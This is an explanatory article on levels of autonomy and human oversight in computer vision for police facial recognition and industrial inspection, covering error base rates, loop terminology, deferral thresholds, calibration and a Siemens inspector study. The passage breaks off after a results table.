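# Autonomy and human oversight in computer vision for surveillance and industrial inspection

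## What does a vision system decide, and where can a person step in?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. Most current systems use neural networks, which learn from large sets of example pictures instead of following rules written by a programmer. Police forces, schools and shops connect this software to cameras to pick out guns or the faces of wanted people. Manufacturers use it to find faulty products on a production line, and the owners of bridges, pipelines and power lines use it to look for cracks and corrosion.

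A vision system's level of autonomy is how much of a given step (sensing, analysis, decision or action) it carries out without a person. Human oversight broadly means that people monitor the system and can intervene when something goes wrong. Both can vary within a single installation. For example, the same software may search a crowd unaided but leave every arrest to an officer.

### From image to action

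A police force using facial recognition in a shopping street first loads a watchlist, a set of photographs of people it wants to find. Software locates each face in the camera's video and uses a neural network to convert it into a long list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The software compares the new list with the one for each watchlist photograph and gives each comparison a score, with higher scores indicating a more likely match. A score of 0.8 means only that the software measured the two faces as more alike than a pair that scores 0.7, not that there is an 80% chance of a match.

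Someone has to set the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. If a comparison scores below it, the system sends no alert and nobody learns that the comparison took place. If the score reaches the threshold, an officer's phone shows the watchlist photograph beside the camera image. The officer compares the two and decides whether to approach and stop the person.

A circuit board on a production line goes through much the same sequence. A camera photographs its components and soldered joints as it passes on a conveyor belt. A model trained on pictures of good and faulty boards scores the image for defects, and a score at or above the threshold triggers a reject signal. In the simplest design, that signal goes straight to a motorised gate, which pushes the board off the belt into a bin within a second or so. In another design, an inspector views the picture on a screen and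 confirms the fault or clears the board before the gate moves.

In both surveillance and inspection, the system scores an image, compares the score with a threshold and, depending on the result, sends an alert or reject signal. A decision and then a physical action follow. A person can step in at almost any point. Before the first image, someone chooses the camera position, lighting, watchlist and threshold. Once there is a score, a person can review doubtful cases near the threshold. A person can also check the signal before it leads to a decision, and may still have time to call off the action after that. Afterwards, an officer can ask for identity papers, a technician can test a rejected circuit board with a meter, and an auditor can review the logs.

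What a person can see depends on which of these positions they hold. An officer who checks alerts, however careful, gets no alert for a wanted man whose face scored just under the threshold, and an inspector who reviews flagged boards doesn't see a faulty board that the system passed. To find those cases, somebody has to examine a sample of the images that the system did not flag or, for the boards, wait for a customer to return a dead product.

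### Two kinds of error, and how common the target is

A false alert flags something that is not there. In a factory, that means flagging a good part as faulty, which engineers call a false reject. A miss is a real target that the system fails to flag, and in a factory, a faulty part that gets through is called an escape. The number of each per day depends on the model, the threshold and the base rate, which is the share of images that actually contain what the system looks for. People tend to underrate the base rate, and a small calculation shows how much it matters.

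Suppose that 100,000 people pass the camera in a day and that 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 20, and it raises a false alert for 1 in 10,000 of everybody else. (Measured police figures vary with the system and the setting; these are round numbers for the arithmetic.)

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 10 | 28 |
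| No alert | 2 | 99,970 | 99,972 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Ten of the 28 alerts point at the wrong person, so an officer who receives an alert and has no other information faces a chance of a little over one in three that it is wrong. The police could still truthfully say that 99.99% of the people who walk past that day and are not on the list do not trigger an alert.

The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of real targets that the system detects and *f* for the share of non-targets that set off a false alert. Then

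share of alerts that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.0002, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.0001, the result is 0.64. If only the base rate changed, so that just 2 people in the crowd were on the list, the system would produce about 1.8 true alerts and still 10 false ones, and 85% of its alerts would be wrong. With 200 listed people in the crowd, about 5% would be wrong. The software is the same in all three cases, so the model's accuracy alone isn't enough to determine how far to trust an alert.

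Factory inspection systems often look for more common targets and use a looser threshold than the watchlist system. If 1,000 of 100,000 boards are faulty, a system that catches 90% of the faulty boards and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones will reject 900 faulty boards and 990 good ones. The other 100 faulty boards will go out to customers. The base rate is fifty times that of the watchlist example, but more than half of the rejects are mistakes because the false-reject rate is a hundred times the watchlist system's false-alarm rate.

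Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the police raised theirs, detection might fall to 80% and false alerts to 1 in 50,000. They would then get 16 true alerts and 2 false ones that day, and misses would rise from 2 to 4. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each error does. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the system compares every face with every photograph on it. If one comparison in 100 million produces a false match, a list of 10,000 photographs gives each passer-by roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alert, and doubling the list about doubles that chance.

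### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the person's position with the metaphor of a loop. A human is *in the loop* when nothing happens until a person makes or approves the decision in that case, as when an officer compares two photographs before any stop. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by default while a person watches and can stop or reverse it, as when a shift supervisor watches the gate reject boards and can press a button to halt it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene while it runs, as when the supervisor goes home and the line keeps running.

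People use these terms much more loosely than the definitions suggest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation, the phrase meant a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it meant a person who authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, it meant someone whose feedback or labels are used for further training. A factory could therefore advertise a human in the loop because an inspector labels images for training, even if nobody approves the system's decisions to reject products.

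In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and the Oxford legal scholar Johann Laux propose distinguishing a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal roles rather than by a spatial metaphor. A person in the loop is *constitutive*, meaning that the process cannot produce a result without their contribution. A person on the loop is *corrective*, meaning that the process produces results by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

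A gate and a switch differ in what happens when the person is away. With a gate, alerts pile up on the phone and the police stop nobody, so a wanted person may walk away. With a switch, the line keeps throwing out boards, including good ones. The person's absence can lead to errors in both arrangements, but the errors affect different people.

A supervisor who watches closely but does not intervene is harder to classify. If the output needs the supervisor's sign-off before it takes effect, Baum and Laux class the arrangement as a gate, even if the sign-off is routine. If it needs no sign-off, the supervisor is on the loop, and the watching does not change what happens to that particular board. Baum and Laux still think the watching matters, because the supervisor would have corrected a wrong rejection.

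People can also correct a system at different times. Baum and Laux recognise live monitoring, limits set in advance, and periodic review, in which somebody reads the logs later and changes how the system behaves from then on. Correction is live if the person can act before the result takes effect, however long the delay. For example, if rejected boards sit in a bin until evening and an engineer may rescue some before the scrap truck comes, that is live correction with a delay, whereas a review the following Monday would be too late for those boards.

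Limits set in advance matter for machinery that moves faster than a person can react. Baum and Laux use the example of a self-driving car whose emergency brake leaves no time for a human veto, but whose trigger distance a human can adjust. Similarly, nobody can react in time to stop the motorised gate on the production line, but somebody can change the threshold that triggers it. This counts as corrective control, and not merely as design, only if the person can see how the system behaves in use and revise the setting, which rules out a threshold that the supplier fixed permanently at the factory.

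Baum and Laux then depart from ordinary usage in holding that only a person on the loop can be an overseer. On their view, overseeing a process means supervising it from outside and stepping in when necessary. An officer whose approval the process requires is part of it, so when that officer approves a bad match, the process has failed and somebody else has to notice. The officer's formal presence is also little evidence of a careful check, because the gate opens even if the officer approves the match without looking at it. Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer requires systematic preparation, conscious monitoring and enough of a real chance to intervene that the person can substantially reduce the risks from the AI. Being on the loop is not sufficient, so a supervisor who has a stop button but cannot see the rejected boards would not qualify either.

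Baum and Laux propose this as a way to use the terms; they chose not to survey existing usage. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that routine approval provides no oversight in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, but Baum is also a co-author of that study. Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) provide somewhat more independent support in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 58 publications on the European Union's AI Act. They also connect "on the loop" with oversight and "in the loop" with active participation in the decision. Mitchell and colleagues, however, treat the human in the loop as a common form of oversight, while warning that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

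The narrower usage draws a useful distinction because it makes us ask who notices when an officer approves false alerts. One could fairly object that an officer who rejects ten false alerts has spared ten people a stop in the street, which most people would call oversight. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they see conflicts of interest in the combination and a danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Among their remedies is a second layer of oversight, in which a separate reviewer would look at patterns across many decisions, such as a month of alerts and the stops that followed, without taking part in any of them.

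A reviewer's independence also depends on how much they rely on the machine to form a judgment. Baum and Laux distinguish reviewers who could reach the same view by other means from those who reason from the machine's account of the case, and they treat the difference as a matter of degree. An officer with two clear photographs can form a view by looking at them. An inspector who sees only a coloured patch that the model has placed over a "suspicious" joint has much less to go on, and is in a weak position to find the model wrong.

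### Ten levels, four stages

The best-known numbered scale for dividing work between a person and a machine comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that people at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and that the scale's levels were meant to counter that view.

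The wording differs between reprints. The list below paraphrases an American Bureau of Shipping version reprinted in an appendix to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020).

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
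5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone and ignores the person.

An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, concludes that staying in the loop is a matter of degree and that the real debate is about which level to choose. Baum and Laux accept that the scale measures degree but find a break between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the system needs a person's approval to act, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person objects.

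The American Bureau of Shipping shows how easily a label can be used on either side of that break. It groups the ten levels under four headings and puts level 5, where the person must approve, under passive decision support. Its heading "human in the loop" covers level 6, where the machine acts unless somebody stops it, and level 7, where it acts and reports afterwards. A buyer who reads "human in the loop" in a specification would benefit from asking what the machine does when nobody responds.

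A single scale is also limited because a system does several things at once. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. They offered the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. The 1978 scale was never intended to guide design, as Sheridan notes in his book in reply to critics who found such guidance lacking.

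The certification company Bureau Veritas applies these stages to ships in a table, also in the National Academies appendix. For each degree of automation, it lists who acquires information, who analyses it, who has authority to decide and who starts the action. At the degree called "human delegated", the system does everything except decide, and a person must confirm. At the two highest degrees, the system is in charge of all four stages. These degrees differ only in whether the crew always hears of the decisions or hears of them in an emergency. That difference matters a great deal to an overseer, but a list of who performs each stage does not show it.

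Here are the police camera and the simple version of the circuit-board line, which has a motorised gate and a log for the shift supervisor. The levels are approximate, and the ten descriptions fit the last two stages better than the first two.

| Stage | Face at the police camera | Circuit board with automatic gate |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Camera films every passer-by unaided: about 10 | Camera photographs every board unaided: about 10 |
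| Analysing it | Software scores each face and applies the threshold: about 10 | Software scores each board and applies the threshold: about 10 |
| Selecting a decision | Alert suggests a match, officer decides on a stop: 4 | Software rejects the board and logs it for the supervisor: 7 |
| Carrying out the action | Officer walks over: 1 | Gate pushes the board off the belt: 7 |

The systems are alike in the first two rows, and the differences that matter to a person in the street are in the other two. The police column's average of 6.25 is misleading because it is close to level 6, at which a machine acts unless somebody vetoes it in time, and no part of the police system works that way. A journalist who called the camera "highly automated" and a police chief who said that humans make the decisions would both be right, because they would be describing different rows.

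Ratings of this kind describe who does what, but it is doubtful that they also predict how well people and machines will perform together. In human factors research, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that the existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Shneiderman (2020) disputes the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The circuit-board line might come close to that if its staff could change the threshold themselves and take boards back out of the bin.

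Even the stage-by-stage table understates the police camera's autonomy in one respect. The level 4 in its third row applies only to the 28 people a day who set off an alert. For the other 99,972, the software decides alone and informs nobody, which is level 9. The threshold determines who falls in each group, so whoever sets it also chooses a level of autonomy. When the police in the earlier example raised their threshold, the software took over ten cases a day from the officer. Eight were false alerts, and two were people the police wanted to find.

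## How does a system choose which images to pass to a person?

With one threshold, the circuit-board line can only leave a board on the belt or push it off. With two, the system passes boards that score below the lower threshold, rejects those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to an inspector. Sending a case to a person is called deferral, and the share of cases the system decides itself is its coverage.

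The theory goes back to C. K. Chow's paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Specialists still call the idea the "reject option", meaning that the machine gives no answer. In a factory, "defer" is a clearer word because "reject" is easy to confuse with rejecting a part.

### What a mistake costs and what a review costs

Chow worked out how an ideal classifier, one that knows the exact probability of every possible answer, should trade wrong answers against unanswered ones. In the simplest version of his rule, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fraction *c* for a deferral. The classifier gives its most probable answer if that answer's probability is above 1 − *c* and defers otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and *c* = 0.2. The classifier then decides alone when either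 answer has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

This version treats both kinds of error alike, which is seldom acceptable in a factory. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, under which the system defers whenever the expected loss from its own answer is at least the penalty for deferring. For a part on a production line, this rule produces a separate threshold for each kind of error.

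Write *p* for the probability that the part is faulty, *E* for the cost of an escape, *F* for the cost of a false reject and *R* for the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The average costs of the three options are then

- pass the part: *pE*
- reject the part: (1 − *p*)*F*
- review the part: *R*

Passing a part is cheaper than reviewing it when the probability of a fault, *p*, is below *R*/*E*, and rejecting it is cheaper than reviewing it when *p* is above 1 − *R*/*F*. Suppose passing a faulty part costs the manufacturer €200 (*E*), scrapping a good part costs €5 (*F*) and a review by an inspector costs €0.50 (*R*). The lower threshold is then 0.50/200 = 0.0025 and the upper one is 1 − 0.50/5 = 0.90. The system may therefore pass a part only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 400, but it may scrap a part that has almost a 1 in 10 chance of being good.

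If the factory had no inspector, the system would need only one threshold, at *F*/(*E* + *F*), or about 0.024. A part with exactly that probability of being defective costs €4.88 on average whether the system passes it or scraps it. Reviewing such a part saves the most money, so if a review cost more than €4.88, no part would be worth reviewing.

The same formula applies to the police camera. If a wrongful stop is 10,000 times worse than having an officer glance at two photographs, the upper threshold is 0.9999. The camera in the earlier example has no upper threshold, because no score is high enough to allow a stop without an officer looking at the photographs first. This amounts to setting no limit on how bad a wrongful stop is.

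Few organisations know these costs precisely. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore replaces them with limits on how often the system may defer, and searches for the pair of thresholds that meets those limits. A factory then does not have to put a price on a missed defect, although its choice of limits still implies one.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

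Now suppose that the inspector misses 20% of the faulty parts and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. A review still costs €0.50, but some escapes and false rejects follow it. Its average cost becomes

0.50 + 0.20 × 200*p* + 0.02 × 5(1 − *p*) = 0.60 + 39.9*p*.

Passing the part is cheaper than human review when 200*p* is less than 0.60 + 39.9*p*, or *p* is below about 0.0037. Rejecting it is cheaper than review when 5(1 − *p*) is less than 0.60 + 39.9*p*, or *p* is above about 0.098. The lower threshold has hardly changed, while the upper one has fallen from 0.90 to less than 0.10.

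| Probability of a fault | Pass | Reject | Review, perfect inspector | Review, fallible inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | **€0.20** | €5.00 | €0.50 | €0.64 |
| 0.01 | €2.00 | €4.95 | **€0.50** | €1.00 |
| 0.05 | €10.00 | €4.75 | **€0.50** | €2.60 |
| 0.30 | €60.00 | €3.50 | **€0.50** | €12.57 |
| 0.95 | €190.00 | **€0.25** | €0.50 | €38.51 |

(Bold marks the cheapest option if the inspector is perfect.)

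At a fault probability of 0.30, sending a part to the fallible inspector costs more than three times as much as scrapping it, even though a case this uncertain seems to call for human review. The inspector misses one fault in five, and each miss costs €200. Scrapping is now cheaper than reviewing for probabilities from 0.098 to 0.90, which is most of the range that looked doubtful before. The number of parts affected depends on how the scores are spread, and a model that scores nearly every part close to 0 or 1 will have few in this range.

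The result is very sensitive to the inspector's miss rate. If the inspector missed 5% of faults instead of 20%, the upper threshold would rise to about 0.30. A factory that sets its thresholds without measuring its inspectors' miss rate is therefore guessing at one of the most important numbers in the calculation. The next section gives findings from such measurements.

The derivation also assumes, probably wrongly, that the reviewer's errors don't depend on the model's score. A faint crack that gets a middling score may well be hard for a person to see too. If so, the reviewer's miss rate is highest among the parts that the system defers, and a test on a random sample of parts would underestimate how often the reviewer misses defects in those parts.

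### Does a score of 0.90 mean 90%?

This arithmetic works only if *p* is a real probability, which a raw score is not. *Calibration* is how closely a model's scores match real probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the parts it scores at 0.8 are faulty. Engineers check this by grouping test images by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its images that show faults. The average gap is the *expected calibration error*. The standard correction, temperature scaling, rescales the network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out images.

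Chow assumed the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they usually aren't, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did badly when the probability estimates were far off. To address this, Fumera's group proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Low thresholds are especially sensitive to errors in the scores. If 1% of parts with a score of 0.0025 are actually faulty, passing one costs €2.00 on average, four times the price of the skipped review. A test of a few hundred parts would be too small to show this error, because either rate predicts only a few faults.

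Maganti (2026) argues in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* that calibration is the wrong target for deferral. In the study, a model marked blood vessels in photographs of the retina pixel by pixel and deferred the pixels where its uncertainty was high. The best combination of uncertainty measure and deferral rule removed about 80% of the errors by deferring 25% of the pixels. Temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error and did not improve deferral.

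Calibration might not help a hospital or factory that always defers the most doubtful tenth of its cases. Temperature scaling changes the scores but keeps their order, so the same cases are deferred. Maganti tuned the thresholds on held-out images, which also corrects for scores that are uniformly too high or too low. A factory that takes its thresholds of 0.0025 and 0.90 from a cost calculation lacks this correction, so calibration still matters there.

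Good calibration is hard when faults are rare. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, studied printing faults on the body of Philips electric shavers. They had so few faulty shavers that they trained an image generator on 50 real pictures and used it to make hundreds of artificial ones. Their main classifier had to distinguish three faults, which were fingerprints, smudges and interrupted print. With 50 training images per fault, most of them artificial, it classified 16 of 24 real test images correctly. With 100 per fault it got 18 right, and with 500 it got 20.

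The calibration error, however, fell from 0.24 to 0.09 and then rose to 0.25, so the most accurate version also had the least reliable confidence scores. These figures could easily change because there were only eight test images per fault, and Sapoutzoglou and colleagues call them preliminary. They have not yet tested the complete inspection line, in which the classifier would send shavers it can't classify confidently to a person.

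### Trading coverage for accuracy

A system that defers more cases usually has a lower error rate on those it keeps. Engineers plot this error rate against coverage, the share of cases the system keeps, and choose a point on the curve. Deferral is only worthwhile if the system would have made errors at a higher rate on the deferred cases than on the kept ones. Deferring at random would reduce coverage without changing the error rate.

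In semiconductor manufacturing, a wafer map shows which chips on a silicon disc failed testing, and the pattern of failures (a ring, a scratch, a cluster at the edge) helps engineers find the cause. Chu and Chung (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, trained a model to sort wafer maps into eight patterns and a "no pattern" class. If the model's top score is at least 0.95, the system gives only that diagnosis. If the score is lower and the two leading patterns are known to resemble each other, the system shows both to the engineer. It sends all other maps to full review.

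On a test set of about 34,600 wafers, the system decided 94.2% alone and agreed with the expert label in 99.75% of those cases. It offered a pair for 1.9% and sent 3.8% to full review. By those rates, the model's first guess was wrong for about 580 wafers, and about 500 of these were among the 2,000 wafers that the system did not decide alone. The other 80 or so were wrong diagnoses that no engineer would have had a reason to look at. The system could decide so many wafers alone partly because 85% of the test wafers had no pattern, and the model recognised those almost perfectly.

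Chu and Chung assumed that a full review costs 1, a wrong automatic diagnosis costs 10 and a check of two candidates costs 0.2. With these costs, offering pairs lowers the average cost per wafer by 19% compared with sending all doubtful wafers to full review. The paper acknowledges that the costs are invented, and the calculation adds no cost when the right pattern is missing from the pair, which happened about one time in twenty. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a review, Chow's rule sets the cut-off at 0.90. Chu and Chung deliberately chose a stricter cut-off because a wrong diagnosis leads engineers to look for the wrong fault in the production process.

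### Learning when to hand over

Engineers can train a model to abstain when an answer is uncertain, instead of adding thresholds to a finished model. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman, 2026) does this with one extra output, called the reserve here. During training, the model divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and the reserve. Its score is *k* times the amount assigned to the right answer, plus the amount in reserve. When the answer is clear, the model does best to assign everything to it, and when the answer is uncertain, it does better to keep some in reserve.

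Butt and colleagues prove that *k* must be between 1 and the number of possible answers for this to work. If *k* is below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the model keeps everything in reserve. If there are four answers and *k* is above 4, a stake spread evenly over all four returns more than it would in reserve, whichever answer is correct, so the model never keeps anything in reserve.

The study tested the method on 266,170 medical device reports from a US Food and Drug Administration database, which the model sorted into malfunctions, injuries, serious injuries and deaths. When the model classified about 90% of the reports and declined the rest, its accuracy on those it classified was 97.23%, compared with 94.68% for an ordinary model that classified every report. When it classified about 70%, its accuracy was nearly perfect. But the reports are text, and the study's manufacturing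 test used synthetic process readings such as temperature and humidity, so neither result shows how well the method would work on pictures of parts.

Strictly speaking, this is learning to abstain, because the training takes no account of who receives the cases the model declines to decide. *Learning to defer* trains the model and the handover rule together, so that the rule sends a case to the person when the person is likely to do better. Mozannar and Sontag gave this approach a firm theoretical basis in 2020. A model might keep a smudge it is only 70% sure about if the inspectors are worse at smudges, and hand over a scratch it is 90% sure about because they almost never get scratches wrong. This would remove the assumption that the reviewer is equally reliable on every kind of case.

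Maganti notes that learning to defer assumes the experts' accuracy is known. A factory with three shifts and regular staff turnover would have to keep measuring its reviewers' accuracy. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, cite a proof that finding the best combination of model and handover rule is computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear models. Their own framework uses two thresholds and assumes that the reviewer is always right.

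### Several answers instead of one

*Conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Its main property, according to *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025), is that if the user accepts an error level of 5%, the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 95%. The method works with any underlying model and does not need calibrated scores.

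Suppose a factory has 999 labelled images that it did not use for training. For each one, an engineer calculates how badly the model's scores fit the true label, for example as 1 minus the score for that label. The engineer ranks the 999 values from smallest to largest and takes the 950th as a limit. For a new image, the set includes every label whose value is at or below the limit. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the value for its true label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that the set includes the true label is at least 950 in 1,000.

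If the prediction set has one label, the system acts on it, and if it has several, the system passes the image to an inspector, who chooses among them. A higher confidence level means more work for the inspector because it produces larger sets, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains.

The 95% is an average over all images, so the error rate can be higher among those the system decides automatically. If 60% of images get a single label and all the wrong sets are among them, more than 8% of the automatic decisions can be wrong while the guarantee still holds. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a study of industrial defects, warns that the sets might never include a rare defect even though the overall guarantee is satisfied. If cracks make up 2% of cases, a system can leave out every crack, include the right label for 97% of everything else and still reach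 95%. A separate limit for each defect would fix this in principle, but with only a few examples of a crack, the sets become too large to be useful. The study therefore controls the average risk over groups of items and gives more weight to severe defects.

A set also isn't always useful to the person who receives it. Chu and Chung compared their system with a simpler one that offered two labels whenever the labels' scores added up to at least 0.95. The simpler system was not a conformal method, but it too chose its pairs by score alone. Only a quarter of its pairs contained two named patterns. Most of the others paired a pattern with "no pattern", which leaves the engineer to work out whether anything is wrong.

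A system can also gather more evidence on a doubtful case before passing it to a person. The algorithm in *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026) examines a wafer one patch at a time and stops as soon as the evidence passes a test based on conformal prediction. If it runs out of patches first, it returns the classifier's best guess, so a factory that wanted a person to review those cases would have to change that step.

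### No errors in 33 cases

*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a system that classifies six kinds of defect in pictures of steel surfaces. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya trained a small neural network on 1,259 greyscale pictures from a public set of 1,799 and kept 270 for the final test. The network gives each kind of defect a score, and the system sends the picture to a person if the top score is below 0.90 or if the two highest scores are less than 0.10 apart. Otherwise the system looks up the decision in a fixed table, which lists scratches as "accept", pitting as "rework" and patches as "reject", for example. A language model writes up the result but can't change it.

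The second condition can never add any cases, because the six scores add up to 1. If the highest is at least 0.90, the next can't be more than 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.80. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya report that the condition added no cases in their test.

The network identified the correct defect in 268 of the 270 test pictures, but the system sent 237 of the 270 (87.78%) to human review. It classified the other 33 without review, all correctly. Both of the network's errors were among the pictures sent for review, but the test did not include inspectors' decisions, so it is unknown whether a person would have corrected the errors.

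How much confidence do 33 correct decisions justify? If the true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 33 cases it gives 9%, compared with an exact figure of 8.7%. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya give a 95% interval for accuracy of 89.43% to 100%, which allows for an error rate of up to 10.6%. Their figure is higher because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one. The test result is therefore compatible with a perfect system and also with one that gets one in twelve automatic decisions wrong. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the system would need to make about 300 automatic decisions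 without an error. To support the threshold of 0.0025 from the cost example, it would need to pass about 1,200 parts, none of them faulty.

The strict cut-off weakened the evidence because it left so few automatic decisions to count. The network was also right about all 223 pictures that scored between 0.60 and 0.90, although their average score was only 0.80. Its scores in that range understated its accuracy, and better calibration would have saved the inspectors a great deal of work. A cut-off of 0.60 would have produced 256 automatic decisions without an error, and an upper bound of about 1.2% on the error rate. That bound can't be claimed yet because the cut-off was suggested by the same test results, so it would need to be confirmed on new pictures.

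The test also didn't measure how the system handles good steel, because every picture in the set shows a defect. In a working mill, most images would presumably show no defect, but the network would still have to choose one of its six defects for each image. "Accept" in this system means only that the defect is minor. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya acknowledge these limits and say the system should not run without an operator's supervision.

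### Where deferral fails

Deferral catches errors that a model is unsure about but misses confident ones, such as those on about 80 wafers in Chu and Chung's test. A lower error rate among the cases the model decides itself may even discourage people from checking a sample of them.

New kinds of defect are a likely source of confident errors. A classifier trained on six defects divides its scores among those six, so it may give a high score to a seventh that happens to look very much like one of them. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues warn that a model trained on few examples can confidently give an unfamiliar defect a known label. Their planned line for shavers therefore puts another model before the classifier, trained only on good shavers, to flag anything unusual. This should help with new defects, but the line accepts any shaver that the first model labels normal, so a defect that model misses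 reaches neither the classifier nor a person.

A change in the images can be just as damaging. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya blurred their test pictures, altered the brightness and added noise, accuracy fell from 99.26% to 87.78% with mild changes and to 38.52% with stronger ones. They don't report the scores of the wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the 0.90 rule would have sent the damaged pictures to a person. Maganti's results are more encouraging. When the retina model moved to two other collections of images, it marked the vessels less accurately, but its uncertainty still separated right pixels from wrong ones fairly well. But a threshold chosen for the old images would no longer give the old error rate, and the conformal guarantee no longer holds once new images stop resembling the labelled ones. Somebody has to notice the change by monitoring the whole line rather than reviewing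 single cases.

Finally, the system may defer more cases than people can handle. If a mill took 10,000 pictures a day and deferred 87.78% of them, as in the steel test, reviewing each deferred picture for ten seconds would take more than 24 hours. Muric and Minton treat the number of reviews as fixed and look for the best thresholds within that limit. When both kinds of error cost the same, the best cases to review are those closest to a probability of 0.5. With the unequal costs in the earlier example, the inspector should start with parts near 0.024, where a review saves the most.

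The factory can raise the price it puts on a review until its staff can keep up with the queue. An increase from €0.50 to €2 moves the thresholds for a perfect reviewer from 0.0025 and 0.90 to 0.01 and 0.60. If nobody adjusts the thresholds and the belt keeps moving, the factory needs a default for parts that nobody has had time to review. At the costs in the example, it should discard any part whose probability of being defective is above 0.024.

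## Do people who check each result catch the machine's errors?

In the cost example, the best thresholds depended heavily on how often the reviewer missed a fault. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) measured that rate at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, using the factory's own circuit boards and staff who knew them well.

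### Circuit boards at Siemens

Each worker judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a fault such as a missing or wrong component. They had 35 minutes, about ten seconds a picture, and could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one. A vision model gave every board a quality score from 0 (almost certainly faulty) to 100 (almost certainly good). The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a fault and that the model could be wrong, but did not say how often.

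The researchers randomly assigned the workers to see either the score alone or the same score with a *heatmap*, a coloured overlay that marks where the board looks different from a good one. All 56 people available on one shift took part. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board, which left 9,600 assessments by 48 workers with an average of 14 years' experience.

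The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards that a worker approved and the share of faulty boards that the worker rejected. Approving every board would give a balanced accuracy of only 50%, even though 86% of the boards were good. The model alone reached 95.6%. Experienced workers averaged 96.3% with the heatmap, but those who saw only the model's score averaged 88.6%, which was worse than the model alone.

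The reported percentages imply that the model was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards. Workers with the score alone overruled 86.4% of its wrong predictions, or about 4 of the 5. They also overruled 6.5% of its 195 correct predictions, which added nearly 13 new errors. Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions and only 1.4% of the correct ones.

| Average per 200 boards | Faulty boards passed (of 28) | Good boards rejected (of 172) | All errors |
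|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Worker with score | 5.0 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Worker with score and heatmap | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

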